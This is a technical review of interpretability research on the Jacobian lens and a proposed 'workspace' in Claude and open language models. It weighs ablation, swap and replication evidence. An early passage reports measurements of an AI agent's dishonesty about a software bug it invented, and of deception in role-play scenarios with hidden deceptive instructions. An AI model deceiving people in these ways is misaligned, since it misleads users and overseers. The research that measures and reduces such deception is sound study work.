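The tasks in the first row also mostly involve choosing from given options, applying a label or copying from a passage, while those in the second usually require the model to produce words that the prompt doesn't supply. Trivia and multiple-choice questions can both require factual recall, but only trivia performance fell sharply. Ablation may therefore interfere partly with finding words, even though it left the most likely next tokens intact. Asking the same questions with and without answer options would help separate this effect from an effect on reasoning.

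The word "automatic" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from J-space could serve as a working definition of automatic processing, but then the claim that automatic tasks don't need J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which new tasks will need J-space.

Limiting the same kind of ablation to the first third of the workspace layers made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 sound more mechanical and use much less experiential language when asked to narrate their stream of consciousness. Other edits of the same size had little effect. The change also appeared when the models described another person's experience. In the unedited responses, "thinking" was in the lens's top ten at 58% of the positions and layers examined. Removing the vectors for such words may have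 made the models less likely to use them, so the result is weak evidence about whether the descriptions reflect an internal state.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks where an AI agent had invented a software bug, training reduced its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

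This is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors. A second test, which used role-play scenarios with hidden deceptive instructions, gave a less clear result. Ablating 63 vectors raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48. More than half of the trained model's increase could therefore be unrelated to the training.

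### Edits that open unused pathways

An edit can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

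The hidden state for an input of 1 is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from an input of 5 changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit uses the difference between the two inputs' first values, which the network ignores, to activate the second value, which is normally inactive. A researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input.

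Makelov and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. They edited information about the order of the names to make the model prefer "John" to the correct answer, "Mary". The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

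| What they edited | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer, trained to have a large effect | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream, trained in the same way | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP layer seemed important, but most of its effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output. Replacing the whole layer had not worked at all. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they argue that edits there are less likely to mislead in this way.

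Lens swaps take place in the residual stream, and they have some further protection because J-lens vectors come from derivatives. If no later part of the model responds to a direction, the derivative along that direction is zero in every context, so the direction is perpendicular to every J-lens vector. A J-lens vector therefore can't include a fully disconnected part like the first value in the tiny network. It could still combine a direction that the model uses weakly with one that is normally inactive but has a strong effect. The concept vectors in the splitting experiments have less protection because they come from averaging states rather than derivatives.

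More broadly, edits may create states the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that common interventions often do this. It calls the changes harmless when they don't affect behavior at the layers under study, unlike "pernicious" changes, which can make an explanation misleading. Double-strength swaps carry a greater risk of creating unnatural states. If doubling applies to the whole change, the state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with −3 and 9. The 25 additional successes at double strength are therefore weaker evidence about the model's normal processing than the original 76.

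For the arithmetic problem, Gurnee and colleagues checked their results with an edit that doesn't use lens vectors. They averaged Opus 4.5's states over many prompts that shared an intermediate result, subtracted the average for the true result from the average for a replacement, and added the difference at one layer at a time. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, and replacing 42 did so at around layer 79. Each number also reached the top of the J-lens readout at around the same layer.

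Nanda thinks this agreement rules out many ways the lens results could be spurious. It is evidence for the order and location of the steps in this calculation, but it doesn't test whether the lens vectors point in exactly the directions the model uses.

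## Null controls and measurements made without the lens

Most of the edits that support the J-lens act along directions that the lens itself identified by their effect on the model's output. Consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, argues that this makes the evidence largely circular. He describes the J-lens as a measure of reportability, the model's disposition to put an internal state into words. On this view, a tool built from reportability will find reportable content, so Gurnee and colleagues were bound to find a workspace that they had defined mostly by reportability.

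Hoel also notes that the logit lens measures what the model is about to say even more directly, and Gurnee and colleagues report that it captures much of the same structure. Hoel adds that if J-space were only reportability, it should be strongest in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues exclude those layers from the workspace because the readouts there match the next token, but they admit that this judgment was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they have no principled definition of the difference. Hoel thinks their theory would be trivial without this exclusion.

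Hoel mainly objects to a claim about consciousness. If a theory defines consciousness as verbal report and also uses verbal report as its evidence, the definition and the evidence can never disagree, so no experiment could refute the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see the same results as a "mechanistic, testable version" of their own workspace hypothesis. The objection is easier to settle for claims about what a lens shows, because we can ask whether each result could have come out differently given how the lens works.

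### Properties the lens did not select for

Gurnee and colleagues say they searched only for verbalizable representations and then found, "rather surprisingly", that these had the other properties of a workspace. This reply is strong for some properties and weak for others.

It doesn't apply to verbal report, where they concede that we should expect some relationship because of how the lens is built. It is strongest for reasoning. A direction could make the model more likely to say "spider" without any later layer using it to look up a number of legs. So the swap that changed "8" to "6" could have failed, and swaps between number words did fail on all 48 trials. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. One answer is that a model could use separate directions for naming a thing and for calculating with it. Sonnet 4.5 seems to do this with line lengths. It uses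 them to place line breaks, but its readouts contain almost no numbers.

The reply is weaker for deliberate control, the ability to hold a concept in mind on request. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to concentrate on a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept reached the top of the readout on a substantial share of trials, compared with almost none without the instruction. But merely mentioning the concept in the prompt had nearly the same effect, so most of the apparent control is priming. Better evidence for control is that telling the model the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out of the readouts far more often than just mentioning it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out.

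A related experiment used a measurement from outside J-space. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and asked it to imagine the code was Python. They then compared the lens's score for "python" with the output of a linear probe for Python code, after removing the probe's J-space component. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 examples of each.

| What the model saw | Lens score for the property's name | Probe outside J-space |
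|---|---|---|
| An instruction to imagine the property | Usually up by several standard deviations | Within about one standard deviation of normal |
| Text that really had the property | Up in some categories only | Up by three to six standard deviations |

The instruction names the property, so priming could explain the first row too, but not the second. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's list, so the lens doesn't show everything a state encodes.

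### Statistics that change with depth

The claim that the workspace occupies the middle layers is based on five statistics, which all change about a third of the way through Sonnet 4.5 and again near the end.

| Statistic | First third | Workspace layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy: how often the lens's top tokens include the model's own prediction | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
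| Excess kurtosis: how far a few tokens stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Autocorrelation: how long the same token stays on top from one position to the next | Near chance | Highest | Falls toward chance |
| Dimensionality: how much of the residual stream the lens vectors span | Small | Most of it | Rises again |
| Similarity between layers | One block | A long block | A small block |

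Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve. If 100,000 token scores follow a bell curve except for one token 30 standard deviations above the mean, excess kurtosis rises to about 8. Shuffling the positions gives the chance level for autocorrelation, so that tokens the lens favors at every position don't count as persistent.

The last row uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, the researchers list how similar every lens vector is to every other. CKA then compares the lists from two layers and gives a score of 1 if they have the same pattern, even if the vectors have rotated.

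All five statistics depend on the same averaged Jacobians, so they aren't five independent pieces of evidence. If the Jacobian for an early layer passed on only a few dimensions, every token's score would be a mixture of the same few numbers. No token would stand out, and the lens would rarely predict the next token. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lack of signal in the early layers may be an artifact of this kind.

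Depth alone could cause some of the crowding among early lens vectors. The Jacobian for an early layer combines the effects of many later layers, so small differences in amplification compound. If each layer strengthens one direction by 10% and leaves another unchanged, the first grows to 2.6 times its original strength after 10 layers and about 300 times after 60. Early lens vectors would then crowd into the few directions that grow fastest, even in a network with no workspace. However, compounding should produce a gradual change across layers, whereas Gurnee and colleagues report a sharp one.

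Persistence is also partly built into the lens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* shows that summing a state's effects over later positions favors directions whose effect stays steady from token to token, such as a document's topic, over those whose effect changes quickly, such as the type of the current word. We should therefore expect the same token to stay top-ranked for several positions.

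Hoel considers the block structure the result least built into the method, because each layer has its own Jacobian. But neighboring layers share almost all the layers that follow them, and every layer's lens vectors start from the same rows of the output matrix. This guarantees some similarity, so the evidence for distinct blocks is the sharp edges between them. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their sampling of 25 layers exaggerates the sharpness and that the transition is more gradual in some models. Hoel also cites an early analysis of open models that did not find such clean blocks.

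In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) measured how much of this geometry comes from the output matrix alone. They compared lens vectors for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families, which gave 207 pairs of models from different families.

| What they compared | Average CKA between models |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
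| Lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Rows of the output matrix, with no Jacobian | 0.64 |
| Lens vectors with the word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

Shuffling the labels tests whether the models arrange words in a similar way at all, and compared with that control, the whole 0.78 looks like a discovery about how models process words. Removing the Jacobian tests whether the lens has found anything beyond the arrangement already present in the output matrix. The Jacobian adds only 0.14 to the agreement obtained with the output matrix alone, and at the first layer it lowers the agreement. Both controls are correct, but Gurnee and colleagues' comparison between layers needs the second kind.

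### Mixing two countries

To check the early boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a word that was partly one country and partly another. A model begins by converting each token into a fixed vector, its embedding. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with the blend

(1 − α) × (embedding of B) + α × (embedding of A)

and raised α from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved from the state for pure B toward the state for pure A. If h(α) is the state for a given blend, this share is

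(h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share always equals 0 at one end of the α range and 1 at the other, so only the path between them is informative. In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 until α reached some threshold, then jumped close to 1.

In a finer measurement, the researchers recorded how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. This width shrank steeply between layers 21 and 42, which makes layer 38 a less precise boundary, because it comes near the end of a gradual sharpening. At the α where the average response favored neither country, individual prompts in the middle and late layers still tended to favor one or the other, which suggests that the model had resolved the ambiguity.

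This is good evidence that something changes in the model at roughly the depth where the lens statistics change, but weaker evidence that a workspace begins there. A slight preference amplified over several layers is enough to produce a sharp switch. If each step squares the odds in favor of the leading country, a 60% share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three steps, without any special region. Hoel similarly argues that a model given an ambiguous input will naturally commit to an interpretation at some stage. Gurnee and colleagues themselves cite work by Janiak and colleagues, who found sharp boundaries of this kind in middle layers when they blended inputs.

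The researchers also reported that the state's component along the two countries' lens vectors switched more sharply, and at an earlier layer, than the rest of the state. Some of this difference is expected, because the residual stream carries the blended embedding forward. The rest of the state may still contain traces of that embedding, and these change in proportion to α.

When the input was an ordinary, unblended country, its name began to appear in the readouts after only a few layers, well before layer 38. The lens can therefore read some information in the early layers, although the current word is probably the easiest thing to read.

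### Other measurements that avoid the lens

The patches on the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 also used no lens vectors. They replaced intermediate results by adding average differences between states, and they took effect at about the depths where the J-lens shows each number reaching the top of its list. Replacing the final answer, 49, worked only in the last few layers, which fits the same pattern.

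Nanda notes that the researchers sampled only some layers, so the steps may overlap more than they appear. The patches are still a better check on the lens than the country experiment, because they confirm where particular contents take effect, not just that something changes.

A third measurement uses only the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues took the directions in which individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream and measured how unevenly the attention heads respond to them. An uneven response suggests that certain heads specialize in those directions. The score rose moderately above the level for random directions near the start of the workspace and fell back soon afterward. This supports the location of the early boundary but does not show what the layers after it contain.

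### Which directions later layers respond to

Gurnee and colleagues used the model's weights to test whether later components respond more strongly to J-lens vectors than to other directions. They were looking for a counterpart to the broadcasting in global workspace theory.

The researchers defined the gain of a direction as the size of the next MLP block's output when its input is that direction alone, divided by the median output size for random directions. J-lens vectors had a gain near 1 before the workspace, about 10 within it, and a lower gain in the final layers. The gain of the directions that the previous layer's neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers note that this measure is an approximation, because the block's response to a direction normally depends on what else is in the state.

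They also found the direction that best matched each neuron's input weights. When half the candidates were J-lens vectors and half were neuron directions from neighboring layers, a J-lens vector was the best match for 60–65% of neurons in the workspace layers and about 15% in earlier layers. This is a large increase with depth, but chance would give 50%, so the lead over neuron directions within the workspace is modest.

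For attention, they looked for heads that strengthen a set of directions and copy each one without turning it into another member of the set. They ran the same search for several comparison sets, including the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps their clusters intact. The best heads for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than the best heads for any other set. Disabling those heads left 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after disabling random heads.

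The rotation rules out the possibility that any equally clustered set of directions would do as well. But rotating the vectors also turns them away from the directions that later layers amplify. A J-lens vector could outperform its rotated copy because it represents a word, or just because it was computed from a derivative that favors amplified directions.

### SAE features that outperform lens vectors

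SAE features make a useful comparison because their training doesn't use the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and measured the kurtosis of the resulting token scores. A feature with high kurtosis points toward a few related tokens. One feature that responds to limits and ranges scored 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops.

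Some high-kurtosis features simply push the model to output a particular next token. After excluding these, the researchers counted at most about 15% of features as aligned with J-space at any layer. They describe the least aligned features as mostly syntax and bookkeeping. Some of these may be missing from J-space only because the vocabulary has no token for them, as with the loop variable.

Later layers responded most to the features best aligned with J-space. When the researchers sorted features into six equal groups by kurtosis, the top group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons and the bottom group for 6%, compared with 17% per group by chance. Gain also increased from the bottom group to the top, and in the early workspace layers the top 1% of features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors.

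Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these features may lie closer to the model's workspace directions than J-lens vectors do, because each J-lens vector has to correspond to a single token. If that is right, J-space only approximates the workspace, and something outside J-space could still be in the workspace.

Selection could also explain why the features do better. They are an extreme group, the top 1% of a dictionary with up to a million features, while the researchers describe no similar selection among the J-lens vectors, many of which belong to rare tokens and word fragments. Comparing the features with an equally selective group of lens vectors would show whether they still do better. The features are also sorted by kurtosis derived from the J-lens, so the comparison is less independent of the lens than it appears.

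### A stricter control for amplification

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* makes it possible to say exactly what the averaged derivative favors. For a direction v of length 1, the size of J v is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the model's response to a small change along v
- the consistency of that response across later positions
- its consistency across contexts

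A token's lens vector is its row of the output matrix carried back through J, which stretches it toward the directions that J amplifies. The same would happen to a vector unrelated to words. Suppose J has 1,000 independent channels, of which ten multiply their input by 10 and the rest leave it unchanged. A random direction in the intermediate state has about 1% of its squared length in the ten strong channels. If we draw a random direction in the final layer and carry it back through J, about half of its squared length falls in those channels. J then amplifies it about five times as much as it amplifies the first direction.

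Gurnee and colleagues measure gain against random directions in the intermediate state, so some of the tenfold gain of J-lens vectors could come from the derivative alone. The example can't show how much, because the gain they measure covers only the next MLP block, while J covers all the remaining layers.

Directions chosen without the vocabulary can also have strong effects. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand steer Qwen3-14B on seven evaluations of risky behavior with the directions that a derivative between two layers amplifies most, which they find without consulting the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* compares J-lens directions with several alternatives on four open models. The J-lens directions were consistently steadier across positions and contexts than random ones. But random directions are an easy baseline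 to beat, since the directions along which the model's states vary most also produced large responses, and on Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens from about the sixth direction onward.

A fairer baseline would give its vectors the same derivative as the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' broadcast comparisons include no such set, so this remains a proposal. A researcher could carry three sets of final-layer directions back through J, rescale them to length 1 and repeat the gain and matching measurements:

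| Final-layer directions | What they share with the tokens' rows | What it would mean if they did as well as the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Nothing except the later use of J | The derivative alone explains the result |
| The tokens' rows after one random rotation | Their lengths and the angles between them | The derivative and the clustering of tokens explain it |
| Random directions with the same covariance as the tokens' rows | The part of the space that the vocabulary occupies | Individual words add nothing to that part of the space |

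Gurnee and colleagues rotated the finished lens vectors, which discards the derivative's bias toward certain directions. The second set comes from rotating the rows first, which keeps that bias and removes only the connection to particular words. The test would need little computation because it reuses the researchers' existing Jacobians.

The same control could sharpen the experiment that split concept vectors into a J-space component and a remainder. Editing along the J-space component changed the model's reports far more often than an equally strong edit along the remainder, although the component made up little of the variance. One would expect this pattern from directions chosen by a derivative, because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that such directions can explain arbitrarily little of the variance in a model's states. A researcher could split the same concept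 vectors using random directions carried back through J, with the same limit of 16, and repeat the swaps. If those swaps succeeded about as often, the component's advantage would come from amplification rather than from its link to words.

This control would not affect the readouts themselves. Random directions have no labels, so they can't explain why "spider" ranks first on a prompt about an animal that spins webs.

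### Sanity checks from older methods

Researchers have had similar doubts about other interpretability methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce a map of the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones and generated the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same map, so their output could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

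The equivalent test for a lens would be to randomize the layers after a stored state, refit the lens and read the same state again. The logit lens would give the same list, because it doesn't use those layers. A J-lens fitted through random layers would probably give something between noise and the logit lens's list, since the residual connection still carries the state forward. We could attribute only the content that disappears to what the later layers have learned.

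Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds information in a model or learns the task itself. They gave every word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels can memorize, so its success on a real task is weaker evidence about the model. They called the gap between the probe's scores on the real task and on the arbitrary labels selectivity.

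This check suits lenses that learn from examples. A researcher could rebuild the template lens with the passages assigned to the wrong words, then test whether it assigns new passages to the same wrong words. If it does, the lens can attach any label to a consistent group of texts. The J-lens learns no labels, so the nearest equivalent is to score the wrong concept on each prompt, as Ni and Zou did with the wrong country.

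*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automated scoring method rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Features that people can describe are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to compute with them, since some of the structure comes from the text.

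A J-lens would fail on a fully random model, but the failure would be uninformative because the model's output matrix would have no meaningful relation to words. A better test would keep the trained embeddings and output matrix, randomize only the layers between them, and repeat the layer statistics, the gain measurements and the country blends. Low dimensionality in early layers and some sharpening of the blends might well remain, since both can arise from depth and nonlinearity. The intermediate concepts should disappear, because random layers cannot compute that the animal that spins webs is a spider. If "spider" still appeared in the readouts, it would have to come from associations already present in the embeddings and the output matrix.

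## Repeating the analysis on other models

Running a lens on a network with randomized layers shows what the lens produces when there is little to find. Repeating an analysis on other trained models tests how much a result depends on the model where researchers first found it. A finding about Sonnet 4.5 may hold only for that model or for language models in general. It may also come from the method, in which case it would appear in any network.

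A failed replication counts against that last possibility, provided the second team fitted its lens well. A successful one is harder to interpret, because if the same pattern appears in ten trained models, the models may share it or the method may have produced it each time. To find out which, researchers need to compare the results with those from untrained layers, or from a lens that skips the layers.

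### Mixed results on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two collaborators saw an advance draft of Gurnee and colleagues' paper and repeated several of its experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted their lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each, where the states are unusually large. Nanda says they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are more mixed.

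| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated for both readouts and swaps |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Association | Poor scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Verbal report | Swaps had a weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-hop facts | Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
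| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The scores for Qwen are not directly comparable with those for Claude. The team had to write new prompts that Qwen could handle, and scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concepts' ranks, which depends mostly on the best ranks. A lens that ranks a quarter of the concepts first and the rest 100th scores about 3.9, almost the same as one that ranks every concept fourth.

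On the association prompts, the team accepted only one answer even where several would fit. Nanda looked through examples and found that relevant words ranked much higher than other words. That is a fair reason to doubt the low score, but it is a judgment made after seeing the results.

The two-hop result matters more because, on Claude, swapping intermediate concepts gave some of the best evidence that the lens finds steps the model uses. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, because the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related that Qwen needed no separate lookup. Swapping the answer also has a built-in advantage near the output, where it directly affects the token whose probability the team measured. Questions whose answers don't resemble the intermediate concept, such as those asking for a country's telephone code, would be a better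 test.

Nanda suggests that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities may explain the poetry and arithmetic results. Both are plausible, but Nanda found the Claude evidence most convincing on these kinds of task. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by patching Qwen with average differences between states, as Gurnee and colleagues did for arithmetic on Opus 4.5. If those patches changed the answer where lens swaps did not, the problem would be in the lens vectors.

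### What the GPT-2 study scored

The beginner's study of GPT-2 looks like a much clearer failure. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. At the remaining layer, it did better by one place, at a rank of about 220.

However, these scores measure next-token prediction, where the J-lens also trails the logit lens in most of Claude's layers. The study did not test hidden intermediate concepts, so its scores do not conflict with the J-lens's success on them.

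When predicting the next five tokens, the J-lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance on GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium, its deficit grew from 5.0 nats on the first token to 7.3 on the fifth. The study interprets the GPT-2 medium result as a sign that greater scale does not help, but the larger model's deficit was smaller at every distance.

In one of the study's checks, leaving out the first 16 positions of each text while fitting the J-lens improved its typical rank for the correct token at early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost the comparison at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few tokens had made no meaningful difference. A choice that hardly matters for one model can therefore change the numbers twentyfold for another, and a team that copies a fitting procedure exactly may end up with a poor lens.

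It is also hard to show an advantage for the J-lens on GPT-2, because the logit lens works unusually well on that model and leaves less to correct.

### Whether the advantage depends on size

*JLence*, a personal code repository, offers some evidence on model size. It rebuilt the method from a blog post's description, applied it to Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction.

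| Model | Layers | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Middle | Level or behind | Level or ahead |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19–26 | 11–14% | 6–8% |

The J-lens does better in the larger models, but only the two Qwen models allow a comparison within one family. The figures seem to contradict the result on Claude, where the J-lens matched the next token less well, but the two results use different measures. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so a lens that is right slightly more often can still have the higher divergence if it gives wrong tokens high probability the rest of the time.

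Model size seems to matter less on a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" in the top five between layers 7 and 13, while the logit lens did not clearly show "Paris" until about layer 22. The J-lens was also earlier than the logit lens in the other three models. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the word could appear by direct association, without the model identifying the country first.

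The spider prompt avoids this problem. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool that shows the readouts of open models, lists "spiders" first for a Qwen model on that question. Single prompts aren't enough to determine how the advantage depends on model size. Running the intermediate-concept benchmark on several sizes of one model family would be a much better test.

### Swaps in smaller models

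*JLence* also repeated the swap of "France" for "China", which changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency. As a control, the repository applied the same edit to prompts about Germany. The control passed in Qwen2.5-7B, where the probability of "Beijing" was about 0.5%. It failed in Gemma-2-9B, where "Beijing" rose to 72%, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where "Berlin" fell from 48% to under 1%.

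In those two models, the edit seems to affect European countries in general. This could happen if the countries' lens vectors overlap, because a state about Germany would then have a sizable "France" coordinate, which the swap would exchange. The edit would have appeared to work as intended if it had been tested only on questions about France.

*JLence* did not reproduce the finding that J-space is used more for reasoning than for automatic processing. In Gemma-2-9B, it removed the 40 main directions of J-space across a band of layers and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size.

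| Tasks | Loss without J-space directions | Loss without random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

According to the repository, the effect isn't selective, because removing random directions damaged reasoning almost as much. But removing the J-space directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random ones did the reverse. Gurnee and colleagues would predict a contrast of this kind. The experiment also removed the same directions from every state, whereas theirs removed the lens vectors most active at each position. A version on the Qwen models that did choose active vectors for each input failed to disrupt reasoning.

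Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, had more success with a different kind of edit. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of national flags and asked for each country's capital. To edit the country, they took several lens vectors for each of two countries and replaced the component of the model's internal state along all of these vectors with the component from a run on the other flag.

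Huang and Wang chose five vectors per country for how well they reconstructed the state, excluding the tokens for the capitals. With these vectors, nearly every answer changed to the other country's capital. When they instead used about eight vectors for forms of the country's name, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada, fewer than half of the answers changed. The model apparently finds the capital using information well beyond the directions for the country's name. This may help explain the weak effects of single-token swaps in Qwen 3.6.

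They also tested whether the model needs these components. Copying the components along 35 vectors from a run on a flag image into a run on a plain gray image restored about 85% of the correct capitals. But in only 15% of cases, copying the components restored the answer and removing them from the original run also destroyed it. The model usually had another way to produce the capital, so a successful swap does not show that the model needs the edited directions.

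### Layer structure in other models

Claims about a workspace also rely on how similar the lens vectors are from layer to layer. Four sets of results report this similarity, and only the first shows three clear blocks.

| Models | Source | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gurnee and colleagues | Three blocks with sharp edges |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Nanda | Four or five bands, with two or three overlapping ones in the middle |
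| Open models of several sizes | An analysis cited by Hoel | No sharp three-block structure |
| Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, three sizes each | Huang and Wang | Similar early layers, then increasingly different later ones |
| Gemma 3, three sizes | Huang and Wang | High similarity across much of the network |

Hoel argues that the third row could refute the account, because if models that behave much like Claude lack the blocks, the blocks can't produce the behavior. But Hoel warns against relying too heavily on the analysis, which someone else ran with Anthropic's released code and isn't an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues had themselves noted sub-blocks in some models.

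Part of the contrast may come from the layer sampling, which exaggerates the edges in Sonnet 4.5. If researchers include only every fourth layer, a change spread over four layers looks like a single jump. Judging blocks by eye adds uncertainty. A fair comparison would sample every model at the same relative depths and use a fixed rule for what counts as an edge.

Huang and Wang tested whether the pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B depends on the amount of fitting data. The division between early and late layers was visible when they fitted the lens on one prompt, and the pattern from 100 prompts was close to the one from 1,000. Random error in the average therefore does not explain the pattern, but the method still might, because it builds in some similarity between neighboring layers. Sharp edges around a middle block would be better evidence for a workspace, but they have not replicated well in other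 models.

Other measurements agree better across models. In all nine of Huang and Wang's models, including Gemma 3, the token the model eventually predicts began to enter the lens's top eight mainly in the middle layers. Concept readouts also improved in those layers in most models, and edits to one concept affected several tasks. So a model doesn't need clear blocks for a lens to read and edit its concepts. However, Huang and Wang marked the boundaries of each workspace by hand, partly from these curves, so, as they acknowledge, the curves cannot independently confirm the boundaries.

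### A geometry shared up to a rotation

Lens vectors from different models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. But the angles between vectors within one model can be compared with the corresponding angles in another. If "dog" lies close to "puppy" and far from "carburetor" in both models, the two arrangements may match even though one is rotated relative to the other. If they do match, a single rotation, which preserves lengths and angles, would map each word's vector in one model to the same word's vector in the other.

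In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow reported that a rotation approximately maps one language model's word vectors onto another's. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 pairings of models from different families, then tested it on 300 other words. If the rotation works, adding a rotated vector to the receiving model should promote the word and shift the scores of other words much as that model's own vector does. The correlation between the two sets of shifts in other words' scores was 0.78 at about half depth and 0.72 in late layers. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and shear, raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted on mismatched words gave a correlation of essentially zero.

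The rotations also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. When they added it to the model's representation of a dog photo, the model reported an elephant. In tests with two copies of an object side by side, editing one half of the image changed the reported object in only that half 92% of the time.

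The match was much weaker for image classifiers trained without text. Rotated word vectors raised the intended category by 3.1 nats, compared with 13.5 for the classifier's own vectors, and closely related categories shared about two thirds of the increase.

Comparing angles makes sense because of normalization. Dividing a state by its size has the same effect before and after a rotation, so rotating a model's coordinates and adjusting its weights to match doesn't change its output. This doesn't work for a general stretch, which changes some states' sizes more than others. What a model computes therefore determines its angles. This argument doesn't imply that two models have the same angles, but Murphy and Brostow conjecture that they do because they learn about the same world.

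### How much the vocabulary explains

The models' output matrices already arrange words in similar ways, which could be a simpler explanation for the agreement. Murphy and Brostow compared those matrices directly, shuffled the word labels, and ran further controls on late-layer agreement between language models.

| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 0.78 |
| Lens vectors, with simple word statistics removed | 0.72 |
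| Rows of the output matrix alone | 0.64 |
| Lens vectors with random layers and the trained output matrix | 0.57 |
| Lens vectors, with the part predicted by the output matrix removed | 0.54 |
| Lens vectors with shuffled word labels | 0.002 |

The word statistics were counts of how often words occur together and similarities between GloVe vectors, an older kind of word representation learned from such counts. These statistics account for much less of the agreement than the output matrix does. When Murphy and Brostow randomized every layer between the embeddings and the output, the agreement was still 0.57, because the residual connections pass the output rows back almost unchanged.

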